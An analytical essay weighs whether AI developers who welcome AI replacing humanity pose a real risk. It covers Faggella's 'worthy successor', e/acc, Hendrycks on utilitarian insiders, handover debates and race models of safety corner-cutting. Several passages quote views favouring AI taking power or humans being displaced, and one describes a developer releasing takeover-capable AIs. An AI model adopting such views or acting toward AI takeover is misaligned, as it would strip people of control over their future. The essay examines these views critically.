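# Whether AI developers who welcome human replacement are a real risk or a rhetorical charge

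## What the charge says and which attitudes it covers

AI succession means AI systems replacing humanity as the leading form of intelligence, with humans marginal or gone. Most people who have thought about it consider it a disaster to avoid, but successionists think it would be good, or at least right. *Alignment and Succession*, an essay opposing successionism, credits the term to Andrew Critch, an AI safety researcher. By the spring of 2026 the word had appeared in the general press.

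Critics say that some of the people who build or pay for the most advanced AI would be content to see it replace us, and that some think it should. On this view, such people have little reason to keep AI under human control and may even think it wrong to try. Because they also have unusual influence over how AI develops, critics consider their opinion a danger in addition to any the technology already poses. Sigal Samuel makes roughly this charge in Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026), a report from an invitation-only symposium in New York. The successionists she describes see AI as "our rightful heir", object to aligning it with human values (making it pursue what people care about), and would hand it the world even if humanity died out as a result.

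The accusation makes two claims, one about what certain people believe and one about what that belief leads to. The first is hard to pin down because at least six attitudes get called successionism, though only some of them fit the term. A person can expect succession, run the risk of it, not mind it, welcome it if the successors deserve it, welcome it whatever the successors are like, or want humans themselves to become posthuman.

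### Expecting it, risking it, not minding it

Dean Ball, a writer on AI policy who works at OpenAI, describes how succession could happen without anybody wanting it. In Hyperdimensional's *The Silent Consensus*, adapted from a lecture he gave at Harvard, he imagines a company whose AI systems do the research, negotiate the contracts, allocate the capital and run the manufacturing, all better than human competitors who use AI as an aid. If human involvement only slows such a company down, its owners have a strong incentive to stop directing it themselves. If this happened across the economy, the result would be what Ball calls "the termination of human primacy". He thinks that many in the industry quietly expect something like this. He does not call it a positive vision, and someone can agree with his forecast without being a successionist.

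A forecast can become an endorsement, though. Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, argues in *The Memetics of AI Successionism* that people who know the arguments about AI risk and build AI anyway feel an uncomfortable tension, and that an ideology which presents our replacement as "desirable, heroic, or inevitable" would relieve it. Builders who believe replacement will happen regardless need not feel bad about their work. Kulveit is explaining why the belief might spread and does not try to estimate how many people hold it.

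Accepting a risk of succession is also different from welcoming succession. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in 2023 that the bad case for advanced AI is "lights out for all of us", and his company kept building it. The Nation's *The “Merge” With AI Has Already Begun* places this remark beside his other statements about the future of the species. Continuing to build despite such a risk invites a serious charge of recklessness, but not of welcoming replacement, since Altman called the outcome bad.

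Indifference comes closer. Over drinks after the New York symposium, a researcher from one of the major AI companies told Samuel that it would be okay if humans did not survive at all, because the AIs had been trained on human text and so the human spirit would in some sense live on. "So on the cosmic level," he said, "I'm okay with it." In Truthdig's *A Tale of Two Extinctions*, Émile Torres, a philosopher who has written a history of thinking about human extinction, calls this "extinction neutralism". The neutralist does not mind whether some "legacy humans" (the transhumanist Ben Goertzel's phrase) live on among their superiors or vanish.

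Strictly, the charge does not apply to the neutralist either, since he does not say that anyone ought to bring about the replacement. Half of it still fits him, because he has no particular reason to prevent the outcome, and that is a fair worry if he works at an AI company. One anonymous man at a drinks party shows that the attitude exists among such staff, but is very little evidence of how common it is.

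### Faggella's worthy successor

With Dan Faggella the label starts to fit properly. Faggella organised the symposium. He runs Emerj, an AI research and publishing firm, and a podcast called The Trajectory, and he has probably done more than anyone else to turn the welcoming attitude into a worked-out position. (He studies the AI market and does not train frontier models.)

If we get artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people across the board, he expects humanity to "fade out" not long afterwards, as Sutner reports in *A vision of an AI future that might not include humans*. He doubts that we will have much control over this and hopes that we can at least arrange "a nice way of bowing out". He told the symposium that consciousness, by which he means the ability to have experiences and to matter morally, could be scarcer and more valuable than anything else. Humanity carries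 it now, but something else might carry it much further and have richer experiences than we can imagine. He concluded that anyone who cares about consciousness should be willing to pass it on, and that it would be parochial to tie our moral hopes "eternally to 23 chromosomes".

Faggella welcomes only a worthy successor, which he has defined as an entity that has "more capability, intelligence, ability to survive and (subsequently) moral value than all of humanity". If "subsequently" means that moral value follows from capability and the ability to survive, then an AI strong enough to push humanity aside would largely prove itself worthy by doing so, and the condition rules out fairly little.

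Others who share the conclusion set different conditions. Faggella interviewed the astrophysicist Martin Rees, a former president of the Royal Society, for an episode of The Trajectory titled *If They're Conscious, We Should Step Aside*. By that test, a superintelligence with no inner life would have no claim on us. The economist Robin Hanson focuses on inheritance. In *Who Are Your "Descendants"?*, published on Overcoming Bias, he argues that "descendant" is a general term in Darwinian theory, with DNA as one special case. He says the descendants most worth indulging take over many of our features, need our support, do little harm to our other descendants and can go on spreading. Advanced AIs, which absorb nearly as much of our culture as they can, strike him as "extra worthy descendants".

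*Alignment and Succession* argues against Faggella that every candidate for ultimate value fails when someone maximises it. A universe with maximum entropy, for example, is a thin cloud of gas, which nobody wants. On this view, Faggella avoids the problem by coining his own word, "potentia", and his position can't be refuted because no one can say exactly what maximising potentia would mean. A reader who commented on the essay defends him, interpreting the worthy-successor project as an inquiry into what kind of process should shape the future, without presupposing that AIs will replace us. This seems generous to a man who talks about bowing out, and the commenter offers it only as his own reading.

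Still, the condition makes some difference, because a person who would welcome only a conscious or benevolent successor has a reason to fight against a bad one. Kulveit points out that people often start by arguing that some form of succession might one day happen and even be desirable, which is fairly easy to defend, but end up relying on a far stronger claim. The stronger claim, which is the only one that gives a reason to hurry, is that the kind of succession we are likely to get if nobody prevents it would be good.

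### Effective accelerationism and its ancestors

Effective accelerationism, or e/acc, is an online movement for fast AI development that the physicist Guillaume Verdon helped to found in 2022 under the name Based Beff Jezos. *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* sets out its reasoning, starting from an idea of the physicist Jeremy England that matter through which energy flows tends to rearrange itself to capture more energy and turn it into more entropy. According to the notes, life does this, evolution favours the forms that do it best, and intelligence does it faster still. The notes treat firms and states as larger organisms of the same sort, and capitalism as a form of intelligence that moves resources towards whichever of them use energy well. They argue that regulation suppresses the variety this adaptation depends on, and that the right course is therefore to follow the "will of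 the universe" and speed the process up.

Critics quote the claim, near the end of the notes, that e/acc has "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate for intelligence and life". The notes contrast this position with transhumanism, the movement to improve human beings by technology, which they describe as too attached to the human form. Taken alone, the claim expresses indifference about what minds are made of, and the notes do not call for people to die out. They also do not represent the whole movement on this point, since only "parts of e/acc", including Verdon, consider themselves post-humanist. An accelerationist can accept the notes' views on markets and regulation without accepting their view on substrates, and presumably many do.

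Verdon's own version is harder to clear of the charge, because it comes close to welcoming replacement unconditionally. The notes do raise Rees's worry that our successors might be "zombies", intelligent but without experience. They dismiss it on the ground that zombies would lose to conscious minds in evolutionary competition. Consciousness is still nominally a condition, but the theory guarantees that the winners will meet it, so nobody needs to check.

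It also rests on a weak step, because we can't infer what we should want from what thermodynamics favours. One reader of the notes illustrated this with an imagined doctor who declines to treat a woman's cancer on the grounds that the universe wills her nutrients to return to the soil.

The ideas are older than the movement. The roboticist Hans Moravec called future machines our "mind children" and said he was less alarmed than many because he saw in them "ourselves in more potent form". Hanson makes recognisably the same argument today. The British philosopher Nick Land, credited in the e/acc notes with the view of capitalism as intelligence, contributed a colder version in the 1990s. According to an essay by the philosopher Vincent Lê, quoted in Science and Culture Today, Land finds joy in the prospect that "nothing human makes it out of the near-future" and thinks people can contribute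 only by getting out of the way. Land fits the charge best because he sets no condition at all on welcoming replacement. Among people with real power over AI, the best-known candidate is Google's co-founder Larry Page, who is said to have called Elon Musk a "speciesist" for taking humanity's side.

### Becoming posthuman, and Torres's objection

Many people in the industry want something else. In a 2017 blog post Altman wrote that humanity could be "the biological bootloader for digital intelligence" and then fade away, or could work out how to merge with the machines. He preferred the merger. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, has written of digital human minds that might one day help humanity "transcend its physical limitations". People with such hopes want us, or some of us, to become a different sort of being, not to be replaced by AI, so they don't meet the definition of a successionist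 and the charge doesn't cover them. Altman rejected replacement in May 2026, when he wrote that OpenAI wanted to build tools for people, "not entities to replace them".

Torres thinks this lets them off far too easily, because there are two kinds of extinction. Terminal extinction happens if our species disappears forever, and final extinction happens if it also leaves no successors. Radical antinatalists who want all suffering to stop want final extinction, whereas successionists want or accept terminal extinction but would consider final extinction a tragedy. A technologist can therefore sincerely say that we must avoid human extinction and still have no objection to the end of *Homo sapiens*, provided that something impressive comes after it. This distinction is useful when reading any AI company's statement about extinction risk.

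In October 2026, Torres used the distinction to criticise the word "successionism" itself. *“AI Successionism” Is Dangerously Misleading* (Torres, 2026) complains that journalists who write only about successionists leave readers thinking that nobody else in Silicon Valley favours a future without our species. Torres describes two rival camps. Successionists would build separate AIs that displace us "like an invasive species let loose on an island". The other camp, which Torres considers the mainstream, rejects that and wants posthumans who are extensions of ourselves, with uploaded minds or radically altered bodies. Both camps would create a posthuman species. Some people hope that ordinary humans will live on beside it, which Torres calls the coexistence view and finds implausible. Torres argues that posthumans would have no reason to keep us, because we would be useless to them and would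 use up resources they could spend on themselves.

That may well be right as a forecast, and Hanson's premise that evolved things are wary of rivals who exist alongside them gives it some support, since unaltered humans would be such rivals. But a person who wants to upload his mind and sincerely expects his neighbours to carry on as before may be naive about them without wanting them gone. Torres grants that Amodei would probably never say in public that our species should die out, and then argues from where Amodei's hopes would probably lead. Torres is right that the word is too narrow to cover every future that ends without *Homo sapiens*. But we learn little about who welcomes that ending from a category wide enough to hold Altman, Amodei and Land together. People also disagree about what is worth preserving. Someone who cares about persons and their continuing lives may feel that humanity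 has survived a merger, while someone who cares about the biological species will say that it has not.

### The neighbouring idea of handover

A related dispute began in autumn 2026 over "handoverism", the view that people should eventually put trustworthy AIs in charge. In Astral Codex Ten's *Against Against Handover*, Scott Alexander, a blogger sympathetic to AI safety, distinguishes it from succession. He defines true successionism as the view that AIs should take power and kill humans or trample on their interests, and he calls it very bad. Handoverists, he says, put human interests first and think AIs might serve those interests better than human rulers do. *Alignment and Succession* partly agrees. It distinguishes control successionism, in which humans no longer direct events, from experiential successionism, in which humans are no longer the beings whose experience makes the world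 matter. It considers a mild form of control successionism, with AIs helping to run institutions, entirely reasonable.

Critics can reply that an irreversible handover leaves people just as powerless whatever the motive, and some in the industry seem to take that point seriously. Jan Leike, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, has disavowed the idea, according to *Being Against Handoverism*. Alexander complains that critics treat people like him as fellow travellers of the true successionists, though he concedes that the essays he has in mind do distinguish between the two.

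Those who doubt the charge altogether go further than Alexander. They argue that genuine successionists are rare, and that what AI companies do depends on profit and competition, whatever their leaders believe about the cosmos. They also argue that the accusation serves mainly to discredit accelerationists and other opponents of regulation, most of whom have never wanted humanity gone.

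## The case that such views are a danger

A belief about humanity's place in the cosmos does not hurt anyone by itself. Critics who call successionism dangerous have to explain how a developer's opinion could threaten people he will never meet. None of them sets out the whole explanation in one place, but put together it goes roughly like this:

1. Some people who develop advanced AI think it would be good, or at least fine, for AI to replace humanity.
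2. Some of those people have real influence over what gets built and how carefully.
3. Because of this view, they attach a lower cost to human extinction than most people do.
4. They will therefore accept risks that others in their position would refuse.
5. Outsiders can't easily see this happening, and couldn't easily stop it if they did.

Most of these claims are empirical. A good anonymous survey could show how many developers hold the view, and checking who controls budgets, training runs and releases could show how much influence they have. How far outsiders can see and stop what a company does depends on laws and institutions, so we can answer that without knowing what developers privately believe. The claim that these developers would see human extinction as a smaller loss is closer to logic, because someone who thinks a future without people could be splendid can't consider our disappearance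 a total loss. If they expect half of the possible extinctions to leave a worthy successor, for example, they would regret only the other half.

The remaining claim is that such people will take risks others would refuse, and the argument is weak without it. This claim is also the hardest to check, since we would have to know what someone else would have done in the same job. The argument also has to be about the same people throughout. It fails if the successionists have no influence and the powerful executives want humanity to last.

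### Influence

In Vox, Samuel argues mainly from influence. She reports that the New York symposium drew staff from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI, as well as people from think tanks that help shape US government AI policy. She also names investors with ties to e/acc. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen listed e/acc thinkers among his "patron saints", and Garry Tan, who runs the startup accelerator Y Combinator, put "e/acc" in his social media profile and invested in Verdon's computer company. In her account, several of the industry's richest men want to escape democratic governments through space colonies or "network states" (settlements that corporations would build and run), and have meanwhile befriended the Trump administration. She thinks they will "take the wheel" unless someone offers a better vision of the future.

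This is good evidence that successionists can get powerful people to listen to them, but weaker evidence that powerful people are successionists. Much of it concerns accelerationism, and an investor can put "e/acc" in his profile simply because he hates regulation. People also attend talks they disagree with. Brad Carson, a former member of Congress, went to the symposium to say that AI should remain a tool. Faggella told him that he was in "probably the only room in the country" where most people disagreed with him. If that is true, the successionist view is very unpopular nearly everywhere else.

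Its unpopularity may not matter much, though. Zershaaneh Qureshi summarises an interview with a writer who studies Silicon Valley much as an anthropologist would. The writer argues that so few people have the skill to build frontier AI that their personal beliefs become "load-bearing" for decisions that could affect a whole civilisation. If that is right, the share of all AI workers who welcome replacement is a poor measure of the danger, because one well-placed believer could matter more than a thousand junior ones.

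In October 2026 Elon Musk, who owns a frontier AI company, gave critics an example when he wrote on X that "propagating super intelligence to the stars" would be a great success for "a biological bootloader". (A bootloader is the small program that starts a computer and then hands over to the main system.) Torres (2026) recounts in *Would the Singularity Foment War?* that many people took Musk to mean that machines should replace us, and that the AI critic Gary Marcus found the post terrifying. The metaphor does suggest something that has finished its job, but Musk did not say that people should disappear. Someone can hope both that AI reaches the stars and that humanity survives to see it.

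The post is hard to reconcile with an earlier event at Musk's own company, xAI. *The Profoundly Dangerous Intersection of AI Welfare and Utilitarian Ethics* (Torres, 2026) describes how Michael Druggan, an xAI employee, argued on X for building a worthy successor. Druggan added that if it killed everyone and used the atoms in our bodies to build data centres, we should "accept that fate". Musk fired Druggan soon after learning of his post. So at least one frontier company has treated open successionism as a reason to fire someone. This is reassuring only up to a point, because nobody at xAI is in a position to fire Musk.

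### Hendrycks's case against the utilitarians

In *Suicidal Compassion* (AI Frontiers, 2026), AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks argues that utilitarians inside AI companies are a greater danger than e/acc. He means total utilitarians, who think the right action is the one that produces the most total wellbeing, counting the pleasure of every being that can feel and subtracting its suffering.

Utilitarians give humans no extra weight for being human. If AIs can feel, their pleasure counts as much as ours, and if they also get more pleasure out of each watt of electricity, the total goes up whenever someone moves resources from people to AIs. The theory sets no limit on how much to move. Philosophers have long objected to utilitarianism by imagining a "utility monster", a creature that enjoys everything so much that utilitarians would have to give it everything. Hendrycks worries that someone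 may soon build an AI that fits this description.

The philosophers Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom have considered the same possibility more calmly. They call such beings "super-beneficiaries" and describe a compromise in which AIs get 99.99% of all resources and humans get 0.01%. Hendrycks takes this as a sign of what utilitarians would choose if they could not have both. But the numbers also support the other side. If wellbeing rises in proportion to resources, giving humans their 0.01% reduces the universe's possible happiness by at most about one part in ten thousand. A utilitarian has a strong reason to let us die out only if our survival would put much more than that at risk.

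Hendrycks's case rests on situations in which a utilitarian developer might risk human extinction. If the public voted to limit what AIs may do and to keep humans in control of everything, such a developer might think that AIs with good values would govern better. He might also fear "lock-in", a settlement that shuts out a far happier future. He might then release AIs capable of taking over, without wanting anyone to die, and accept that extinction could follow. Hendrycks allows that perhaps none of the utilitarians he has in mind would endorse human extinction, but he thinks some of them would risk it.

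Some old jargon shows how people can come to see human extinction as less bad without feeling callous. According to Hendrycks, Bostrom's now-closed Future of Humanity Institute sometimes distinguished "x-risk", a threat to intelligent life that began on Earth, from "hx-risk", a threat to humans in particular. If humanity vanished and blissful AIs inherited the cosmos, that would be an hx-catastrophe but hardly an x-catastrophe. Someone who cares mostly about x-risk can therefore work hard to prevent existential disaster and still not defend humanity against being replaced by such AIs.

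Hendrycks fears utilitarians more than accelerationists for two reasons. He thinks utilitarian reasoning is more common among the industry's leaders, and that it spreads more easily because it sounds kind. An employee who says that the fittest should survive will get into trouble, whereas one who talks about reducing suffering can argue openly. The second reason seems right to me about what people can politely say, though that doesn't quite measure how dangerous a view is.

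Hendrycks's evidence for the other reason is thin. He writes that a "large fraction" of people involved in AI development are utilitarians or lean heavily that way, but supports this mostly with personal ties to effective altruism, a movement for doing as much good as possible that is closely linked to utilitarianism. Dario Amodei shared a house in 2016 with Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded two of the movement's central organisations. Karnofsky now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei. Amanda Askell, who leads work on the personality of Anthropic's models, was once married to Will MacAskill, another of the movement's founders. Hendrycks adds that effective altruists hold the leading alignment jobs at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, but doesn't name them.

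These ties show that some senior people at Anthropic belong to a social network with utilitarian leanings. They do not show what any of those people would do if human survival and total happiness conflicted, and a marriage is poor evidence of anyone's moral theory. Hendrycks cites no survey. His only figures are estimates by one researcher, Critch, that about 10% of AI professionals are comfortable with human extinction because they think AIs will be morally superior, and about 5% because they think AIs will be fitter to survive. Hendrycks uses these estimates to support a claim about the profession's leaders, but they cover the whole profession. A person can also think AIs will be morally superior to humans without being a utilitarian.

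### Replies from effective altruists

One reader sympathetic to effective altruism agreed that creating a flourishing, sentient superintelligence would be good, but pointed out that anyone who wants this still has to solve the alignment problem. A misaligned system would pursue whatever arbitrary goals it ended up with and would have no particular interest in wellbeing, whether ours or its own. Successionism is therefore a bad argument for rushing. The reader also thought there must surely be a way to build such a superintelligence without wiping out humanity.

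This is a strong reply to anyone who expects a utilitarian to build recklessly. If most badly built AIs would fill the universe with something worthless, he has as much reason to be careful as anyone else, and perhaps more, because he thinks so much is at stake. The reply is weaker against the scenario that worries Hendrycks most, in which the developer has given AIs the values he wanted. The danger then comes from his willingness to let them overrule everybody else, which is more tempting once alignment is solved.

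Another reader objected that effective altruists are, if anything, obsessed with preventing human extinction. A utilitarian might want humans to survive and stay in charge because he doubts that AIs can feel anything, suspects their lives would be miserable, or isn't confident they would make a good future. These reasons are sensible, but they depend on his current beliefs about AI minds. If he became convinced that AIs were conscious and happy, most of these reasons would no longer apply, while someone who values human survival for its own sake would not have to change his mind.

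Readers also complained that Hendrycks treats utilitarianism as false because he dislikes its conclusions. Slave owners would have disliked the conclusions of impartial reasoning too. The objection is fair as philosophy, but it does not weaken the claim that such views are dangerous. Even if utilitarianism were true, a person who would sacrifice our lives for a larger sum of happiness would still be a threat to us.

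Hendrycks wants the US government to treat utilitarian influence on AI as an "insider threat", and eventually to block it, once AI systems can do more of the research themselves. Officials would then have to judge employees by their ethics. Strict controls on who can release a model, and on whose authority, would protect just as well against the rogue utilitarian in his story. They would also protect against spies and employees with grudges, without anyone having to investigate the staff's moral views.

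Torres worries about a slower route that such controls would not block. In this scenario, utilitarians at AI companies could persuade policymakers to grant moral standing to AI models, which would give governments a respectable reason to make human needs a lower priority. Because this requires no secret act, it is less like an insider threat and more like ordinary politics, in which people who disagree can organise and vote.

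### What outsiders can see and stop

The critics make a stronger case when they say that the public knows little about what AI developers believe. Samuel got into the symposium only by agreeing to name nobody except the keynote speakers. Hendrycks suspects that accelerationists in the industry generally keep quiet, because companies know how bad such opinions would look and may fire people who express them. He may be right, and Druggan's case supports him. But we would also hear little if there were hardly any successionists, so the silence isn't evidence that there are many.

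The public often learns about such views from people with an interest in publicizing them. In November 2026 the news site Axios cited unnamed sources who said that top AI executives were pushing back against a common view inside Anthropic that humanity should surrender some decisions to superintelligent AI. *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy*, a blog post from that week, quotes the report along with an old slide, released during litigation, that describes Anthropic's vision as a "utopia ruled by god in a box". Amodei called the suggestion that he wanted to surrender human free will absurd, and said he had always wanted legitimate democratic processes to govern AI. *Being Against Handoverism* says that "top AI executives" mostly means OpenAI, Anthropic's main rival. Even if the Axios report is entirely accurate, it describes a partial handover, not succession.

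Outsiders would do better to look at a company's conduct than at what its leaders privately hope for. Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, has called for companies to report to the government how much of their AI development they have automated. Officials could check these reports and would learn from them how close a company was to letting its systems run themselves.

It is harder to stop a company than to watch one, and *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy* is mostly a complaint about this. It objects that nobody voted for the attempt to build machines that can replace people, and that when companies do consult the public, they ask only about details. For example, Anthropic and a nonprofit partner asked roughly 1,000 Americans to help revise the principles that guide Anthropic's model Claude, but did not ask them whether Claude should exist. Amodei has told CBS that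 he might accept some kind of joint oversight by democratically elected governments, though he expects it would take years to arrange.

The statistician Olle Häggström, whose Substack article on successionists Torres mentions, takes a similar line on the wider question of how much extinction risk is worth accepting for the benefits of superintelligence. He thinks somebody should at least ask ordinary people's permission. One reader replied that the result might surprise him, and said they would happily accept a 1% risk of extinction in return for long, good lives for everyone else, and would think seriously about 20%. This reader was not a successionist and was thinking mainly of living people who could be cured of their diseases. Plenty of people may be willing to take risks that others would refuse, for reasons unrelated to replacing humanity.

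The lack of an outside veto is a problem at every frontier AI company, even one whose leaders care about humanity. A drug company whose chief executive cared nothing for patients would still need a regulator's approval to sell its drugs, so the executive's character would matter less. Critics of successionism care so much about what a few AI developers think because little prevents those developers from acting on their views.

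### Kulveit's forecast

Kulveit expects successionism to gain supporters, even if it has few today. *The Memetics of AI Successionism* rests on a neuroscience theory that the brain constantly makes predictions and tries to reduce its errors. Clashing beliefs also produce a kind of error, which we feel as discomfort. People are always recombining old ideas, and they repeat the combinations that ease a common discomfort. Across a population, this works like a search for ideologies that ease it, so no one has to design the one that spreads.

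Besides the unease of people who build AI despite knowing the risks, Kulveit names other sources of discomfort: sadness at becoming obsolete, dread, the wish to be on the winning side, and a long and mostly justified habit of thinking that new technology makes life better. A successionist story can address all of them at once, partly through the idea that humans were never so wonderful. He expects the pressure to be strongest among those who work closest to advanced AI, and to grow as advanced AI approaches. He also suspects that chatbots will spread softer versions of the story, since people tend to become attached to chatbot characters that claim to be conscious and talk about partnership.

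Kulveit predicts that some successionist ideologies will appear and attract followers, especially near the frontier of AI development. This prediction would hold even if those followers remained a small minority. He calls successionism a less common outcome and lists other ways to relieve the tension, such as thinking that it is better for the good guys to build advanced AI first, or that the risk is not really so high.

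There is some evidence that the discomfort exists. Palladium's *Make Yourself Human Again* (2023) describes "doomer accelerationists" who, on a good day, think that building AI will help us learn to control it. On a bad day they admit that it won't, and carry on because they can't think of anything else to do. More recently, the writer Ruxandra Teslo described helplessness among people who create AI, some of whom want an outside force to stop them. But those people have felt the discomfort without becoming successionists, so discomfort alone does not make someone a successionist.

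People can also explain the opposite belief, that AI threatens humanity, by its psychological appeal. Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (2026) tries to explain fear of AI by placing it in a long series of popular predictions that technology was about to end civilisation, including nuclear winter, overpopulation and resource depletion. Its writer concludes that the demand for such predictions far exceeds the supply of actual apocalypses. One reader of Kulveit's post similarly suggested that some people may enjoy believing in AI risk because it makes them feel they know a momentous secret. Kulveit replied that successionism is a special case, because it doesn't help anybody predict or do anything and almost no philosophers endorse it, so something other than its merits must explain its appeal. He granted that he has some of the same concerns about belief in doom. The Palladium writer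 concedes that each prediction of disaster should be judged on its own reasoning. Successionism should be too, because explaining why a belief is comforting doesn't show that it is false.

Researchers could test the forecast by surveying the same AI staff anonymously every year, asking both how likely they think a catastrophe is and whether it would be acceptable for AI to replace humans. If Kulveit is right, acceptance should be more common among staff who think the risk is high than among those who think it is low, and it should rise as the systems improve. It should also be more common among staff than among academics who know the same arguments but don't build AI. If the academics accept replacement just as often, the arguments themselves probably persuaded both groups.

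Following people as they change jobs would also help. If building AI produces the belief, people should become more sympathetic to it after they join a company and less so after they leave. If they already hold it when they join, companies are attracting successionists, and Kulveit's mechanism explains less. An OpenAI employee who posts as roon suggests a third possibility. He claims that taking the coming of powerful AI seriously, and betting on it, has been the best predictor of success for any organisation in recent decades, and that organisations end up giving more and more of themselves to it whatever their original goals. On that account, enthusiasm for a machine future spreads because the enthusiasts succeed. To distinguish this from Kulveit's explanation, a survey would have to ask people how anxious they are as well as what they believe.

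## The case that profit and competition decide what gets built

If roon is right that organisations prosper by betting on powerful AI, the successful companies might look much the same whoever ran them. Training a frontier model costs so much that a developer has to raise money from outside investors, who expect revenue. Customers pay for whichever model does their work best, and the nearest rival is rarely more than a few months behind. A chief executive who slows down for humanity's sake loses customers, then investors, and perhaps the job, so one who speeds up because he wants AI to replace humanity is doing what the market would have made him do anyway. His views on humanity's future would explain very little about what his company builds.

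Sceptics who say that profit and competition decide what gets built can mean two different things. They may think that leaders' beliefs make no difference at all, in which case companies whose leaders hold different beliefs should end up behaving alike, and none should give up much money for safety unless it has to. Or they may think only that competition limits how far leaders can act on their beliefs. Hardly anyone would deny this second claim. If the first were true, nobody would need to care which executives are successionists.

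Anthropic is a good test of the claim that profit and competition decide what gets built, because people who left OpenAI founded it to be more careful. A Bloomberg columnist, whose piece Mint carried in September 2026, complained that it was "building ever more powerful agents" and did not seem to have many more safety staff than its rivals. The columnist blamed the pull of a coming share sale that could value the company at $2 trillion, but also ideology, in particular Anthropic's belief that letting less cautious companies get ahead would be more dangerous. That belief makes sense only if Anthropic has rivals, so it is hard to say whether conviction or competition drives its decisions.

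### A race to cut corners

The standard formal treatment is *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), which models several teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability, c, with every value between 0 and a maximum, µ, equally likely. Each team then chooses a level of safety, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. The losers' precautions don't matter, because nobody uses their AI.

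A team gets a payoff of 1 if it wins and its AI works, and 0 if there is a disaster, whoever caused it. If a rival wins and the rival's AI works, the team gets 1 − e, where e is what Armstrong and colleagues call "enmity". A team with an e of 0 doesn't mind who wins, while a team with an e of 1 thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that no team knows how capable anyone is, including itself. All n teams then choose the same safety level, and each wins 1/n of the time. Now let one team shave a tiny amount, ε, off its precautions:

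- Its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning is worth s × e more to it than losing, because with probability s the AI works and the team gets 1 instead of 1 − e. It therefore gains εse/µ.
- When it does win, which happens 1/n of the time, a disaster is now likelier by ε. It therefore loses ε/n.

Teams stop cutting safety when the gain equals the loss, at a safety level of s = µ/(en), or at complete safety if that value is 1 or more. With two teams, a capability ceiling of 1 and an enmity of 1, each team settles on a safety level of one half, so the race ends in disaster half the time. If neither team had cut safety, each would still win half the time, and its expected payoff would be 0.5 instead of 0.25.

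The other cases follow from the formulas that Armstrong and colleagues derive for teams that know more. With the capability ceiling still at 1, the chance of disaster is:

| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any capabilities | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

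More enmity between teams makes disaster more likely. Adding teams can too, and so, more surprisingly, can knowing more about capabilities. A team that knows it is weak can compete only by cutting precautions, and a team that sees a rival close behind has to cut them to stay ahead. Raising µ, the importance of skill relative to risk-taking, always reduces the danger, because cutting precautions gains a team little when skill mostly decides the winner. If µ is high and teams know only their own capability, adding teams can even make disaster less likely, since the winner will probably be a strong team that doesn't need to take risks.

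The case in which everyone knows everyone's capability is closest to today's industry, where companies can try out each other's released models. Suppose the leader is ahead by 0.2 and the runner-up's enmity is 0.5, meaning it values the leader's success half as much as its own. If the leader chooses a safety level of 0.4, its AI works two-fifths of the time, which is worth 0.2 to the runner-up. To overtake, the runner-up would have to drop its own safety below 0.2, and its AI would then work at most a fifth of the time. It therefore has no reason to overtake, but it would if the leader took any more precautions. In general, the leader's safety level equals its lead divided by the runner-up's enmity, which in this example leaves a 60% chance of disaster.

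The leading company's own enmity does not appear in that formula. In its purest form, the sceptics' case is that a company that raised its safety would lose to a rival willing to take half the precautions, even if its chief executive were the most conscientious person in the industry.

The runner-up's values do matter, however. For simplicity, Armstrong and colleagues assume that everybody scores a disaster at 0, but their method still works without that assumption. Suppose the runner-up is a successionist who scores a disaster at 0.5, because he thinks the AI that replaced us might be a worthy heir. If the leader kept its safety at 0.4, overtaking would now be worth about 0.6 to him and staying behind only 0.5. Because of his beliefs, even a careful leader would have to cut its safety to 0.2 before he no longer gained by overtaking, which would raise the chance of disaster from 60% to 80%.

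That example is generous to the critics. A successionist who expected most disasters to produce worthless machines might score disasters at 0.1, and the leader's safety would then fall only from 0.4 to 0.36. Still, the race model doesn't do much to support the claim that values make no difference, because enmity is a value too, and teams can change it. Armstrong and colleagues suggest building trust, sharing discoveries and merging projects, and *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) extends their model to companies that promise to give away part of any enormous profits. The market alone doesn't determine the number of teams either. Conviction helped start both OpenAI and Anthropic, and each new company added a competitor.

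The model also makes every team choose its precautions once, before a single race for a single prize, whereas real companies can speed up and slow down. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models two firms that choose their speed at every moment, from a complete pause to top speed, while safety research advances at a steady rate. The danger depends on how far the leading firm is ahead of that research. At intermediate levels of danger, two outcomes are stable: both firms race, or both keep pace with safety research. Keeping pace is easier to sustain when the danger is greater, when safety research moves faster and when firms are more patient. But racing remains a stable outcome even when safety research moves almost as fast as the firms can.

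*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) puts numbers on a similar choice. Two firms that always play safe earn 59 points each. A firm that cuts corners against a safe rival earns 121.6, unless a disaster wipes out its winnings, so cutting corners earns more on average only if the chance of disaster is below roughly 52%. If both firms cut corners, each earns 68 unless disaster strikes, while one that switched to safety alone would earn 5.4, so neither gains by switching until the risk passes about 92%. Between those two figures, a firm does best by copying whatever it expects the other to do. Competition therefore allows either outcome in that range, and what the leaders believe about each other could decide which one occurs.

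### Promises that gave way

The sceptics' best evidence from real companies is a promise that Anthropic withdrew. In its first Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, the company promised not to train or release models capable of catastrophic harm unless it had safeguards that kept the risk acceptable, and to pause if those safeguards weren't ready. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that pledge. Amodei and the board approved the change unanimously, according to Slashdot's *Anthropic Drops Flagship Safety Pledge*, a summary of TIME's report. Jared Kaplan, the chief science officer, told TIME that it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

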